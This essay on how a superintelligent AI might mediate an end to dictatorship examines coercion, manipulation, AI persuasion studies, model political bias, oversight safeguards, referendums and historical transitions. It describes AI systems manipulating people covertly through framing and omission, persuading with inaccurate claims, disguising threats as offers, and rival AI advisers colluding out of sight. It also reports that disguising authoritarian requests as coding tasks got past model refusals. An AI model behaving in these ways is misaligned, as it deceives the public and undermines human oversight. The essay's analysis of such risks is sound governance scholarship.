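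An automated workforce, like oil, would give a ruler income that required little work from his citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that rulers with such income tend to repress people when threatened. If they are right, a ruler with millions of obedient machines would have even less reason to make concessions.

On the other side, one of the Econlib commenters thought that North Koreans might be freer if Kim Jong Un had more power, because he would no longer have to fear his own officials. A ruler whose guards were machines could release prisoners without worrying about a coup. If AI also made the country much richer, he could share most of the wealth and still live as well as he wanted. This is possible, but his people would then depend entirely on his goodwill, which is domination even if he was generous.

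If the ruler replaced his generals with machines, the people who supply the chips, maintain the machines and control their instructions might become his new coalition. They could refuse to cooperate or even turn the machines against him, so they might matter as much to a mediator as the generals had. However, they would probably be few, and some could be foreign companies with no stake in the country's freedom.

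*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve very rapidly. A ruler who expects to have a loyal automated army in three years has good reason to prolong the talks until then. If he signs earlier because he still needs his soldiers, he may break the agreement once he can replace them. A settlement reached now would therefore need to specify who will command an automated army, even if the country doesn't have one yet.

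## Keeping threats, persuasion and the mediator's own leanings out

A ruler may sign a settlement because he is afraid of the mediator, and his people may accept it because the mediator persuaded them. In either case, the decision would be the mediator's, even if people wrote every clause. The settlement could also reflect political opinions that the mediator doesn't know it has.

### When an offer is also a threat

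Most modern philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make somebody worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline to compare the proposal with, which could be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen.

The two baselines usually agree, but Nozick described a case where they don't. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he tells the slave that he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

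Suppose a superintelligence could disable a ruler's army overnight. It might make any of these proposals:

- If he holds elections, it will arrange a safe exile for him, and if he refuses, it will go away. This looks like an offer on either baseline.
- If he doesn't hold elections, it will disable his army. He may have no right to an army that he uses against his own people, so morally he might lose nothing he was owed. But he would prefer the normal course of events, in which he keeps the army, so by Nozick's rule this is a threat.
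- It was going to disable his army tomorrow, but it won't if he holds elections. Compared with what was about to happen, this is an offer, just as the slave owner's proposal was.

The last proposal shows how easily a powerful mediator could disguise a threat. If the baseline is what would otherwise happen, a mediator that decides that can make any threat count as an offer by planning the harm first. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also thought the normal course of events was an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making a worse offer. According to a course handout, *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly what would happen if the person making the proposal took no part. By that baseline, the last proposal is a threat, because the army would be fine without the superintelligence.

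Even an offer of exile can put pressure on the ruler if he knows what the mediator could do. In the earlier bargaining example, he got 70 without a deal. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the mediator will remove him for refusing, leaving him with nothing, refusing is worth only 56 to him. He would then accept some terms he would otherwise have turned down, even though nobody had threatened him. Kiener mentions a similar worry about prisoners, who may feel unable to refuse a guard's request, however polite.

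*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most accounts since Nozick focus on how the coerced person's situation changes. An alternative, which Kiener attributes to Scott Anderson, focuses on the coercer, who uses a large difference in power to limit what the other person can do. On this account, a mediator with overwhelming power isn't coercing anyone until it uses that power. The distinction is reasonable, but it would do little to reassure a ruler who couldn't tell whether the mediator would use its power.

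A superintelligence could therefore make a genuine offer only if the ruler believed he could safely refuse. A promise not to remove him probably wouldn't be enough. The mediator might have to give up the means of removing him before the talks began, in a way the ruler's own experts could check. It would then lose the pressure that might have won better terms for the population.

Some philosophers think that a real offer can also coerce. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes how this dispute bears on whether employers coerce workers into accepting jobs. Kiener gives David Zimmerman's view that an offer coerces if the person making it also keeps the other party from something better, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from working elsewhere. By this standard, a mediator that organised sanctions and then offered to lift them would coerce the ruler.

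Joel Feinberg went further with the example of a millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill, but the woman has no acceptable way to refuse. A superintelligence might be able to cure diseases that no hospital in the country could treat. If it offered the cures on condition that people approved the settlement, many would vote yes whatever its terms. It should provide such help regardless of the vote, or leave it out of the negotiation.

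### Does coercing a dictator wrong anyone?

Kiener contrasts a robber who threatens to shoot unless he gets the money with a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. Some philosophers hold that only illegitimate proposals are coercive, so the officer isn't coercing the gunman. Others say he is, but with justification. On either view the gunman has little reason to complain, and a ruler who stays in power by jailing people seems to be in a similar position.

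A fairly close historical case is Haiti in September 1994, when Jimmy Carter, Colin Powell and Senator Sam Nunn went to talk to the generals who had overthrown President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The generals agreed to give up power while American paratroopers were already in the air. Their leader, Raoul Cédras, went into exile in Panama, and the American government rented his houses. It is hard to see how this wronged Cédras, since Haitians had elected Aristide by a large majority and Aristide supported the intervention.

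But a ruler can also sign away things that belong to his people. In March 1939, Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, and Hermann Göring told him that German planes would bomb Prague. Hácha signed, and the Czechs lost their country. Both he and Cédras gave in to threats of military force. The main difference was that the Czechs, unlike most Haitians, did not want the agreement.

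Coercing a ruler may do him little or no wrong if he loses only power he had no right to, but it can wrong the population if they haven't asked for it. They bear the risk of a crackdown, and they may have preferred slower change. A mediator that threatens the ruler is acting as a liberator and needs the stronger authority which that role requires. Its threats would also make the next dictator less willing to meet with it.

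A ruler's coerced signature may not secure a settlement either. Kiener notes that wrongful pressure doesn't always invalidate consent; it depends on how serious the threat is and what the person is consenting to. The threat of losing his army is about as serious as any a ruler can face, so it could invalidate his consent. The settlement might not need his consent if it rests on the population's free consent, but he would still have a plausible excuse for breaking it as soon as he could.

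### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing people means telling them something true and letting them decide what follows, while persuading them means giving them reasons for a particular conclusion. Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats it as a form of power, a way of getting people to do what they weren't at first inclined to do, and says that distinguishing it from persuasion and coercion is both important and difficult.

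The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including exaggerating an option's advantages, making someone feel guilty, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on yours. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, while others call it a kind of trickery or pressure. Daniel Susser and two colleagues, in an influential definition, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss, but it describes the main danger from a superintelligence quite well.

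A mediator can influence people covertly without saying anything false. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if he says that 10% die. Similarly, a mediator could tell people that nine out of ten transitions like theirs had been peaceful, or that one in ten had led to civil war. Deliberately choosing one wording over the other can be manipulative, though some writers argue that it can't be, because the mediator has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers them well with the example of a passenger on a packed train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

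Human mediators usually don't know exactly how their wording will affect people, so most of their influence is accidental. A superintelligence might be able to predict the effect of every adjective, in which case choosing an adjective would also mean choosing its effect. One way to avoid this would be to choose randomly among several accurate wordings. If people who read different versions reached different conclusions, everyone would also learn that the wording mattered.

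Influence matters because people can't validly consent to something they have badly misunderstood. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists the usual conditions for valid consent. The person must communicate consent openly, without coercion, while mentally fit and paying attention. She must intend to consent and must meet any legal requirements, such as a minimum age. Her relevant beliefs must be true and complete, and the party asking for her consent must not mislead her or hold her in subjection.

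No voter has complete beliefs about a constitution, so "complete" has to mean something like knowing the facts that would change her mind. But the mediator would have to judge which facts those were, and if it left one out because it wrongly thought it unimportant, her consent could be worth less. Singh also describes how people accept whatever terms a website offers, because the terms are complicated and nobody will negotiate them. Forty million people could approve a 300-page settlement for similar reasons.

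### How persuasive AI systems already are

Two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Science* study, reports on 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

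Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide information and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they had tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at first by 26.5.

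The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but in the most persuasive conditions nearly 30% were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, and made more mistakes as they did so.

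In the *Nature* study, which looked at real elections, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election, knowing it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Support for a candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100 after three rounds of messages, more than political advertising usually achieves (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later.

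Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the effects were about three times larger in Canada and Poland. In Poland, the effect fell by 78% when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts. Although the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Gaps in a mediator's knowledge could make it unintentionally unfair to one side in the same way.

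Unlike these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

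| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but this could have been due to chance. Only slowing the AI down closed the gap. It normally wrote almost 300 words at once with no delay. When the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which again suggests that it had been winning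 by saying more.

People were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

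When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after Studies 1 to 3, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had practically disappeared. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### A far better persuader, and people who have never had a free press

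We can't predict how persuasive a superintelligence would be from these numbers. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much computing would gain less than 10 points, which is a large effect but not control over what people believe. However, computing isn't a good guide, because two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points after OpenAI trained them differently following the initial stage. There may also be psychological limits to how far a short conversation can move anyone.

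A mediator might talk to people every week for years rather than in one short conversation, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or people would stop listening. It could also focus on the few people who matter most, such as the opposition's negotiators. A small average effect on the public is therefore little reassurance if the mediator can persuade a committee of twelve.

A 13-point shift could easily decide a referendum held the next day, but once the shift had faded to 2 points, it would decide only a fairly close one. A few months without conversations about the settlement before the vote would therefore be useful protection, provided that the mediator stayed silent and the ruler didn't use the time for his own propaganda.

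All the people in these studies lived in countries with competitive elections and many competing news sources. People raised under censorship might be easier to persuade because they have heard fewer of the facts. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Censorship would also make the AI's claims harder to check, and even the British participants, who could have looked things up, rarely recognised a false one.

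On the other hand, someone who has listened to propaganda all her life may distrust any confident stranger with a lot of facts. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A dictator could use this by telling everyone that the mediator worked for a foreign power. His warning might protect people from manipulation but also put them off accurate information.

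### Which politics does the mediator have?

A mediator that sets out to win political freedom already has one political commitment, which it can declare. Its less obvious preferences are harder to deal with. For example, it might find parliaments more natural than councils of elders, or think a religious party needs more explaining than a secular one.

Current models have measurable leanings. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, gave several models a psychological questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, asked for their opinions of world leaders, and asked them to name role models. The models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but they rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. They also quite often named authoritarian figures as role models, even when the question wasn't about politics.

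Maarten Buyl and colleagues used a less direct test in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked models to describe around 4,000 political figures, then had the models judge how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from Chinese and Western developers, and between languages within the same model. Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong newspaper publisher and critic of Beijing, was described more favourably in English than in Chinese.

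This would be a serious defect in a mediator. A Uyghur who wrote to it in Uyghur, a Han official who wrote in Mandarin and an exile who wrote in English might each get a slightly different account of the same dispute. The likely cause is that a model learns each language from what people have been able to publish in it. If censors have removed most criticism of the ruler from a language, a model trained on the rest may pick up some of the censors' opinions. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but more intelligence wouldn't automatically remove the cause.

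A model's leanings can also shift people's political views without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with models that leaned toward the Democrat. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but the Democrat's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

A model that speaks in favor of democracy may still help a dictator. In an informal test of leading models, some refused openly authoritarian requests, but all complied when the tester hid the request in a programming task. Another language model judged most of the answers, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. A government could easily hire people to disguise its requests this way. For example, a ruler might ask a mediator for a database to help deliver food during the transition, and get a list of opposition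 households.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no system can be completely neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and developers must choose the system's training data and design. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and suggest ways to get closer to it. A system can decline to answer, present several reasonable views, or be open about its bias, and people can use several systems that lean in different directions.

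A mediator can't decline to answer very often, since people need its help to negotiate. Presenting several reasonable views would be more useful, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. If the mediator leaves out monarchy because hardly anyone in its training data takes it seriously, people who would want a king may never learn that monarchy was an option.

### Safeguards that clever arguments can't get around

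If the mediator published every conversation, journalists and rival experts could look for lies, and people could check whether it had told them and the ruler different things. But the transcripts would identify dissidents, and negotiators would be less willing to explore concessions if they expected the public to read every word. The researchers who ran the 2026 persuasion experiments withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. The mediator might publish its conversations with negotiators after a delay and keep those with ordinary citizens private.

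Transcripts are most useful for catching lies and broken promises. They are much less useful for catching a mediator that says only true things but skillfully picks which ones to say. A human reading the transcript can see the twelve facts it gave a farmer, but not the thirteenth that would have changed his mind. Another AI might notice the omission if it were about as capable as the mediator.

Each side could have its own AI to point out what the mediator had left out. A little evidence suggests that this favours the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) describes debates between models on subjective questions. The results supported the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. We don't know whether this would still be true of highly capable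 systems.

An adviser much weaker than the mediator would be badly outmatched in an argument with it. Advisers of equal ability would help more, but if they came from the same developer, they might share the mediator's leanings and never question them. The developer could also decide what the advisers would and wouldn't argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn about persuasive AI in general. Advisers from competing countries would be better at catching assumptions that systems from one developer share. But they could also make a private deal with each other, as the American and Chinese superintelligences do in the scenario *AI 2027*. Unless the advisers agreed, people would still have to decide which one to believe.

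**Limits on persuasion.** A rule could stop the mediator from recommending how to vote, or limit it to short, slow messages. In the 2026 experiments, the limits on length and speed made a frontier model only as persuasive as the best humans. They might not work on a superintelligence, which could choose the most effective 50 words instead of sending 300.

Limiting what the mediator does may be safer than slowing it down. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI suggested better ways to phrase messages while people argued about politics online, and people could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. Their partners thought the conversations went better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but their views on policy didn't change. A mediator limited to this kind of help would have less opportunity to win people over to its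 own position, but it would also be much less useful to people who needed to know what a clause meant.

An independent body could measure the mediator's effects instead of controlling its methods. It could choose 2,000 people at random, let half of them discuss the settlement with the mediator, and give the others a summary by a panel of human experts. If support on a scale from 0 to 100 typically varied by 25 points from person to person, the measured difference in average support between the two groups would be accurate to within about 2 points. This would work even if nobody understood how the mediator persuaded people.

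The comparison couldn't show whether a shift in opinion was good or bad, since people might change their minds because the mediator had corrected a mistake in the human summary. But a large difference would be a reason to delay the vote and find out what caused it. The comparison wouldn't help protect the ruler or a dozen negotiators, because an average over so few people would mean little.

**Human-written proposals.** If people drafted every proposal and the mediator only answered questions about them, it would have much less power to set the agenda. It could still influence the drafts by explaining at length why one would fail and saying little about another. Asking it the same questions about each draft, such as who would lose from it and how someone could abuse it, would make this harder. People could still ignore a warning and keep a clumsy clause about grazing rights because their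 village had agreed on it.

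## Consent to the settlement, and the record of imposed and agreed reform

Even if people draft every proposal themselves, the negotiated settlement will contain clauses that hardly anyone wanted, such as an amnesty for the secret police. The population therefore needs a way to accept or reject the finished settlement, and countries have used several.

In a referendum, voters accept or reject the whole text. An elected assembly can argue over the details, but voters then depend on representatives they may barely know. The decision can also be split into several votes, as it was in Spain. In December 1976, a year after Franco's death, Spaniards approved a law that allowed free elections. They elected a parliament in June 1977, and in December 1978 they voted on the constitution it had written. A provisional constitution, like South Africa's, sets the rules for a few years while an elected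 body writes a permanent one.

### Votes that mean little

In March 1979, weeks after the fall of the monarchy, Iranians voted yes or no on whether their country should become an Islamic Republic. More than 98% of the votes were yes. Nobody had yet published a constitution, so voters didn't know what an Islamic Republic would be. Someone who wanted a secular republic could vote yes to a system she disliked, vote no and appear to support the king who had fled, or stay at home.

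A single vote on the whole settlement also hides what people think of its parts. Suppose 80% of a country wants elections and 70% opposes the amnesty. The settlement could still pass easily if most people want elections more than they mind the amnesty, and the old police chiefs could then claim that the nation had forgiven them. If people voted on each clause separately, they would probably keep the elections and reject the amnesty, but the ruler agreed to elections only in exchange for the amnesty. The mediator could hold a non-binding vote on each clause alongside the binding vote, so that the overall result isn't taken as approval of the amnesty.

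Fear can make a vote an unreliable measure of consent even when the question is fair. In January 2014, six months after the army removed Egypt's elected president, 98% of voters approved a new constitution. The police had arrested activists for putting up posters urging a no vote. Fewer than 40% of eligible voters took part, and that low turnout is probably better evidence of Egyptians' opinions than the 98% approval.

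People may also say yes because they can't bear the alternative. In 1958 France asked its African colonies to approve a constitution that would keep them in a French-led community. Any colony that voted no would become independent immediately and lose French help. Only Guinea voted no, and French officials left soon afterwards, reportedly taking telephones and light bulbs with them. For people living under a dictatorship, the alternative to a settlement is usually that the dictatorship continues. In the earlier bargaining example, people got 10 out of 100 without a deal, so they had reason to vote for any settlement that gave them 11.

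When it is dangerous to vote no, a no result is still strong evidence of what people want, but a yes result is weak evidence. In 1980, after years of censorship and mass imprisonment, Uruguay's generals put their own constitution to a referendum, and 57% of voters rejected it.

### Voting on the freedom to vote

To cast a meaningful vote, people need to read the settlement, hear the arguments against it, campaign, and trust that their votes will stay secret. These are many of the freedoms the settlement is supposed to give them, so the vote is circular in the same way as Buchanan's proposal to create safe conditions first and ask for consent later.

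Chile found a partial way out in 1988. General Pinochet's constitution required a vote on whether he should rule for another eight years. In the weeks beforehand, his government lifted the state of emergency, let exiles come home, and gave the opposition 15 minutes of television a night for 27 nights. Opposition volunteers also ran their own count. Chile was still a dictatorship, but these narrow freedoms were enough for 56% of voters to reject him. In 1989 Chileans approved constitutional changes in a second referendum, and then elected a president.

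A mediator could plan for two votes from the beginning. The first would approve only an interim period of, say, two years, during which nobody could go to prison for speaking or organising. This vote wouldn't have to be very fair, because it would commit people to very little. The second vote, after that period, would decide on the permanent settlement.

If a no in the second vote would bring back the dictatorship, people will again accept almost anything. If it would keep the interim freedoms in place while somebody writes a new draft, people can safely refuse a bad text, but those who preferred the old order cannot vote for it. A ballot with three options (the settlement, a new draft, or the old order) would be fairer to them. But it could produce the kind of cycle described earlier, and a win for the old order would endanger everyone who had spoken freely in the meantime.

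### What happens when outsiders remove a government

All this takes time, and a superintelligence might be tempted to remove the ruler first and hold the votes later. The best-known study of human attempts to do this is *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), by the American political scientists Downes and Monten. It examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which one government removed another country's leader by force or threats, while the country formally stayed independent. The full data set has 107 cases going back to 1816 (Peceny 2014, *Article Review 26*).

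The effect of invasion on democracy is hard to measure because governments don't pick their targets at random. If they mostly invade poor and divided countries, those countries might have stayed undemocratic anyway. Downes and Monten tried to correct for this by matching each target with countries that were similar in ways that affect democracy but kept their governments. The targets gained little democracy on average and were no more likely than the others to become stable democracies. Democratic invaders did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

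Results were worst when outsiders replaced the leader and left the rest of the system alone. In a policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten explain that leaders installed by foreigners often have few supporters at home, so they have good reason to avoid honest elections. Their examples include the Shah of Iran after 1953 and Pinochet after 1973. A bloodless coup like the one in *AI 2027* would avoid a war, but the new leaders might depend just as much on whoever installed them.

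Attempts by outsiders to build democratic institutions, for instance by organising elections, were associated with more democracy in both a simple comparison and a statistical model with 6,618 observations. With matched countries, however, the relationship was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. Downes and Monten conclude that elections are not enough unless the country is already fairly rich, has few ethnic or social divisions, and has governed itself democratically before. The countries easiest to invade tend to be poor and weak, so they are the least likely to meet these conditions.

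They also found that democracy often followed when an invasion restored a recent democracy, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands after the Second World War. Those countries had lost their democracies to a German occupation, so we can learn little from them about creating a democracy where there was none.

The results depend on which cases count. Peceny points out that the study leaves out foreign interventions that helped settle civil wars, such as Bosnia's in 1995. Some countries also became democracies after UN peacekeeping missions. The study excludes American pressure on friendly dictatorships too, as in El Salvador in the 1980s, because the ruler stayed in place. Adding these cases might make intervention look better, but adding failed attempts to overthrow governments, such as American support for rebels in Angola, might make it look worse. Peceny expects the additions to cancel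 out but says nobody can be sure. Several of the cases he thinks might improve the record ended in a negotiated settlement, so they resemble mediation more than invasion.

In a reply to Downes in Boston Review, Mary Kaldor objects that governments rarely fall for purely foreign or purely domestic reasons, so the useful question is how outsiders should get involved. This is a fair criticism of treating all interventions alike, but it doesn't explain the poor results of forcible intervention.

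The damage can go beyond a failure to democratise. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, an extract from an essay by Downes, says that more than 40% of countries where foreigners change the government have a civil war within ten years. That figure alone doesn't show how many of those wars the interventions caused and how many would have happened anyway. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, looks at two centuries of cases and concludes that imposed changes make both civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely.

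### Does it matter who writes the constitution?

Reform may do better when the public takes part than when it is imposed. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011 in *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015). By their count, democracy increased in 62 cases and stayed the same or declined in 70, so a new constitution by itself predicts very little. Countries where more people took part in making the constitution were more democratic afterwards.

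Public participation seems to matter most at the beginning, when someone decides who will write the constitution. This counts against a mediator's plan to negotiate privately and hold a referendum at the end, when people can only accept or reject choices others have made. But a government that invites the public to help write a constitution may already be more willing to share power, which could explain part of the result.

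*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) gives more credit to agreements among rival political leaders. It covers constitutions that countries adopted or put into effect under democracy between 1900 and 2015, and compares how democracy changed in countries with and without such agreements. Inclusive agreements were associated with larger gains in democracy, especially in the first years, while the parties to them were still about equally strong.

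The two accounts are closer than they look. Eisenstadt's later article *Being There Is Half the Battle* finds that including the main groups in society can improve democracy even if few ordinary citizens take part, as in Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014. It also notes that three of the most participatory processes ever, in Iceland, Egypt and Chile, failed or didn't last. Tunisia's success was temporary too. Its president suspended the parliament in 2021, and the next year a constitution that gave him far more power was approved by about 95% of those who voted, on a turnout of about 30%.

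This suggests that a mediator should invite the groups that could wreck the settlement as well as the wider public. An online consultation with millions of people won't help much if the army and the largest minority are absent.

### Japan, 1946

In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the Allied occupation of Japan, rejected the Japanese government's cautious plans for a new constitution and told his own staff to write one. About two dozen Americans produced a draft in roughly a week. They told Japanese ministers that accepting it would make the emperor safer, and that MacArthur might otherwise take it to the public himself. The cabinet published a version in March as its own work, and occupation censors kept newspapers from revealing who had written it.

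The Japanese did have some say. In April they elected a new lower house, with women voting for the first time. Its members debated the draft for months, added a right to a minimum standard of living, and passed it by 421 votes to 8. But the country was occupied, and they couldn't have chosen to keep the old constitution.

In 1947 MacArthur told the prime minister that Japan could review the constitution after it had been in force for a year, and hold a referendum if necessary, but the government did not do so. After the occupation ended in 1952, conservatives campaigned to revise the constitution, but in the elections of 1955 and 1956 they failed to win the two-thirds majority they needed in both houses of parliament. As of 2025 it had never been amended. Because a minority could have blocked any change, its survival doesn't prove that most people always liked it. Still, the Japanese had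 decades of free elections in which they could have turned against it.

Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old on MacArthur's staff who had grown up in Tokyo, drafted the article of Japan's postwar constitution that made husbands and wives equal. Japanese officials objected that it didn't suit their country's customs. But Japanese women had been campaigning for political rights since before the war, so the value was less foreign than the officials claimed. An outsider who imposes a value may be taking a side in an argument already under way among the people affected.

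Japan also met the conditions that Downes and Monten describe. Before the Americans gave it a constitution, it already had an industrial economy and little ethnic diversity, and in the 1920s it had been run by party governments and had given all adult men the vote.

### Iraq after 2003

Iraq used almost every procedure for consent and still didn't reach a settlement that all its main groups accepted. The Americans who led the 2003 invasion had come to bring democracy, but the occupation authorities at first wanted Iraqis they had chosen to write a constitution. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's leading Shia cleric, declared that only an elected assembly could write it, and he largely got his way.

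Iraqis elected an assembly in January 2005 to draft a constitution. Most Sunni Arabs did not vote, because they were afraid or objected to the election, so they won very few seats. The drafters later brought in unelected Sunni representatives, but finished the constitution without their agreement, under pressure from a deadline in the interim constitution.

In October, 79% of voters approved the constitution. The rules gave minorities a veto by letting two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces block it. In Anbar, 97% of voters rejected it, as did 82% in Salahuddin, but only 55% did in Nineveh, so it passed. Just before the vote, political leaders had promised the Sunnis a review of the constitution, but the review never led to an amendment.

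Sectarian violence had started before the referendum, so the referendum didn't cause the war that followed. But winning a national majority helped little when the people with the most to fear from the new order had rejected it. According to Downes and Monten's brief, the war killed over 100,000 Iraqi civilians by conservative estimates, and ten years after the invasion Freedom House rated Iraq as barely more democratic than before. The effort wasn't a complete failure, because Iraqis have continued to hold competitive elections, which they never could under Saddam Hussein.

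### Bhutan, 2005–2008

Bhutan's former king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, is the closest recent parallel to a well-meaning superior power that decides people should be free. He was very popular, and nobody was forcing him to give up power. In 2005 he published a draft constitution and announced that Bhutan would hold its first parliamentary elections in 2008. He and the crown prince discussed the draft at public meetings around the country, where many people begged him to keep ruling. He replied that a country shouldn't depend on the luck of getting a good king, and in December 2006 he abdicated in favour of his son.

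It is hard to know how many of his subjects really opposed elections. Some may not have meant it when they told the king in person that they preferred his rule, since that was the polite and safe thing to say. But the Bhutanese had recently watched a civil war in Nepal, and they could reasonably worry about what political parties might do.

In 2007 Bhutan's government held practice elections with four invented parties named after colours. The yellow party, which stood for tradition and used the king's colour, won 46 of the 47 constituencies. Nearly 80% of voters took part in the real election in March 2008, and the new parliament adopted the constitution in July without a referendum. Five years later voters removed the governing party, which left office peacefully.

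People seem to have accepted the new system, but they had no way to refuse it, so it was still imposed by decree. The king reduced this problem by giving people power over his successors, since his constitution lets parliament and the voters force a king to step down. A mediator that introduced freedom against people's stated wishes could at least give them the power to end its own role.

The story leaves out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking Bhutanese who fled or were driven out of the country in the early 1990s, under the same king. Most were still in refugee camps in Nepal in 2008 and had no vote. A mediator that interviewed only people inside Bhutan would have found a contented population and a beloved ruler, partly because many of those who disagreed were no longer there.

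### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and much of the old system stayed in place. Downes and Monten found this kind of imposed change least likely to lead to democracy.

Several firms polled Venezuelans within days. Premise surveyed 600 people through a mobile app for The Economist and found that 80% supported the capture and 13% opposed it, according to CiberCuba's *El 80% de los venezolanos apoya captura de Maduro y exige elecciones* (2026). AtlasIntel surveyed 1,539 people in the country and found that 47% supported the military operation, just over a quarter opposed it, and nearly 28% said they didn't know, according to The Straits Times' *Venezuelans say Machado should lead country after Maduro’s capture*. Differences in who was sampled probably explain some of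 the gap. Fear may explain some too, because security forces were going after anyone they suspected of supporting Maduro's removal.

The poll results were much more consistent on what should come next. Two-thirds of Premise's respondents wanted a new presidential election, and most of that group wanted it within six months. In a poll by the Venezuelan firm Meganálisis, more than 90% were grateful for Maduro's removal, but 94% didn't want his former officials to lead the transition (WLRN's *Poll shows Venezuelans are grateful to Trump* (2026)). Only 14% of AtlasIntel's respondents wanted Rodríguez in charge, while 52% preferred the opposition leader María Corina Machado.

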